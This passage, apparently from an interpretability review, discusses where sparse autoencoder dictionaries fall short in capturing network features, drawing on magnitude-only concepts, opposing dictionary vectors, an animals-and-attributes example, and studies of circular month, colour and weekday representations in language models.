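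Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction and differ only in strength, at lengths 1, 2 and 3. No single flat boundary isolates the middle one, and none of them can be told apart by angle. Neither design could give each concept its own latent, however many latents it had. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions, both on artificial data and on real activations. Their new design, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it recovered some of the missed concepts. They conclude that no SAE design will be best for every network. A dictionary can therefore lack a concept because of its encoder, in which case adding vectors would not help.

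*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary of 32,000 vectors on DINOv2 and found pairs pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. Each pair seemed to represent the two ends of one scale. SAE weights cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two vectors for what may be a single feature, which makes features harder to count. The paper also proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the model represents an image patch by its closeness to a few landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. Each attention head, a part of the network that mixes information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and an average always lies between the vectors that went into it. On this hypothesis a concept is a bounded region, and a vector moved far enough in the concept's direction leaves it.

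### Animals made of attributes

Even if every feature is one-dimensional, a single dictionary may not be able to list them all. Lucius Bushnaq described a hypothetical language model with features for 1,000 animals, whose directions all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace. The model uses both the animal and the attribute directions. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the "size" direction, perhaps to answer questions that have nothing to do with animals.

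A smaller version shows why no dictionary can have both sets of values as its weights. Let "size" and "fur" be two perpendicular directions, and let

bear = 0.8 · size + 0.6 · fur

When the model represents a bear, a circuit that reads "bear" gets 1, one that reads "size" gets 0.8, and one that reads "fur" gets 0.6. If a dictionary contained all three vectors and used these values as weights, the sum would be twice the activation. To reconstruct the activation, the dictionary has to use only "bear", only "size" and "fur", or all three at lower weights. In each case, at least one latent has a different value from the one its circuit reads.

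With 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, an SAE would probably learn a latent for each animal, since activating one latent is sparser than activating up to 50. The dictionary would then have no latent for size, and a circuit that reads size would appear to depend on 1,000 different animals. If the dictionary contained only attributes, the circuit for facts about elephants would appear to depend on 50 attributes. The example resembles composition, but with "blue square" one could at least say that the network used colour and shape.

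In this example, the model has no direction for an elephant that is independent of what elephants are usually like, so it can't fully separate an elephant from its size. One could therefore object that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is just a common combination of them. But a list of attributes alone would omit the directions that the circuits for animal facts read, and the dictionary was meant to find the variables that the network uses. Nobody has shown how often features share a space in this way in real networks. If they do so often, the right dictionary size differs from the number of features, and researchers would have to look for features in the weights that read from the activations.

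### Curves from ordinary features

Peng and colleagues accept that activations form curves but argue that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce them. They used the Gemini model to embed the 366 dates of a leap year, each written as a month and a day. They then picked 12 month-related latents from their largest dictionary and applied principal component analysis to those latents' weights. The dates formed a curved arrangement, as they did in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents, analysed the same way, also produced one for 374 colours written as six-character hex codes. The analysis left out the dictionary vectors, so the curves must come from which latents are active together, not from how their vectors are arranged.

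Twelve separate latents, one for each month, can produce a circle even if their vectors don't lie in a common plane. Suppose each latent also fires weakly on dates just outside its month, so that neighbouring months are correlated. If the correlation between two latents depends only on how many months apart they are, the main patterns in the data are a sine and a cosine running through the year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

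The colour latents also responded to texts and paintings, so they are not specific to hex codes. But Peng and colleagues chose both sets of latents and the range of colours by inspection, and latents that each cover part of a continuous curve would produce the same plots. For example, a latent that is strongest in March and fades into April could be a feature for March or could cover one section of a circle that represents the whole year.

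Retraining could distinguish the two accounts. If months or colours are separate features, new runs with a suitable k should find latents that peak at the same dates or hues, and a larger dictionary should not keep adding more of them. If the latents are tiles, their peaks should shift from run to run and their number should grow with the dictionary. The eight vectors turned by half a step show that the usual similarity threshold would miss such shifts, so one would have to compare the peaks directly. Months are a poor test because their names already provide boundaries. Curve orientation in a vision model would be better because it has no obvious boundaries. Peng and colleagues' examples come from a single dictionary, so they don't provide this comparison.

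A second test is to look between the peaks. If a feature is continuous, ordinary inputs should fall there too, and moving an activation there should have an intermediate effect. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tried this with the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations around it in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Moving activations at layers near the output gave smoother changes, which may be why earlier experiments suggested a continuous ring.

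Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, as if the gaps between days represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the plane, along the direction that separates early from late, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

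Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre as the two days became more equally likely, but stayed close to one day's direction. In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from shifts that affected all seven days alike. After Gupta and colleagues removed those shifts, seven separate clusters remained.

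An ordinary latent with a varying weight would behave in much the same way, so the circle of weekdays, the best-known circle in a language model, may need only seven vectors, with one active at a time. This is weaker evidence about other concepts, because weekdays have only seven values and part of the step pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves. Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts, such as colour, for future work.
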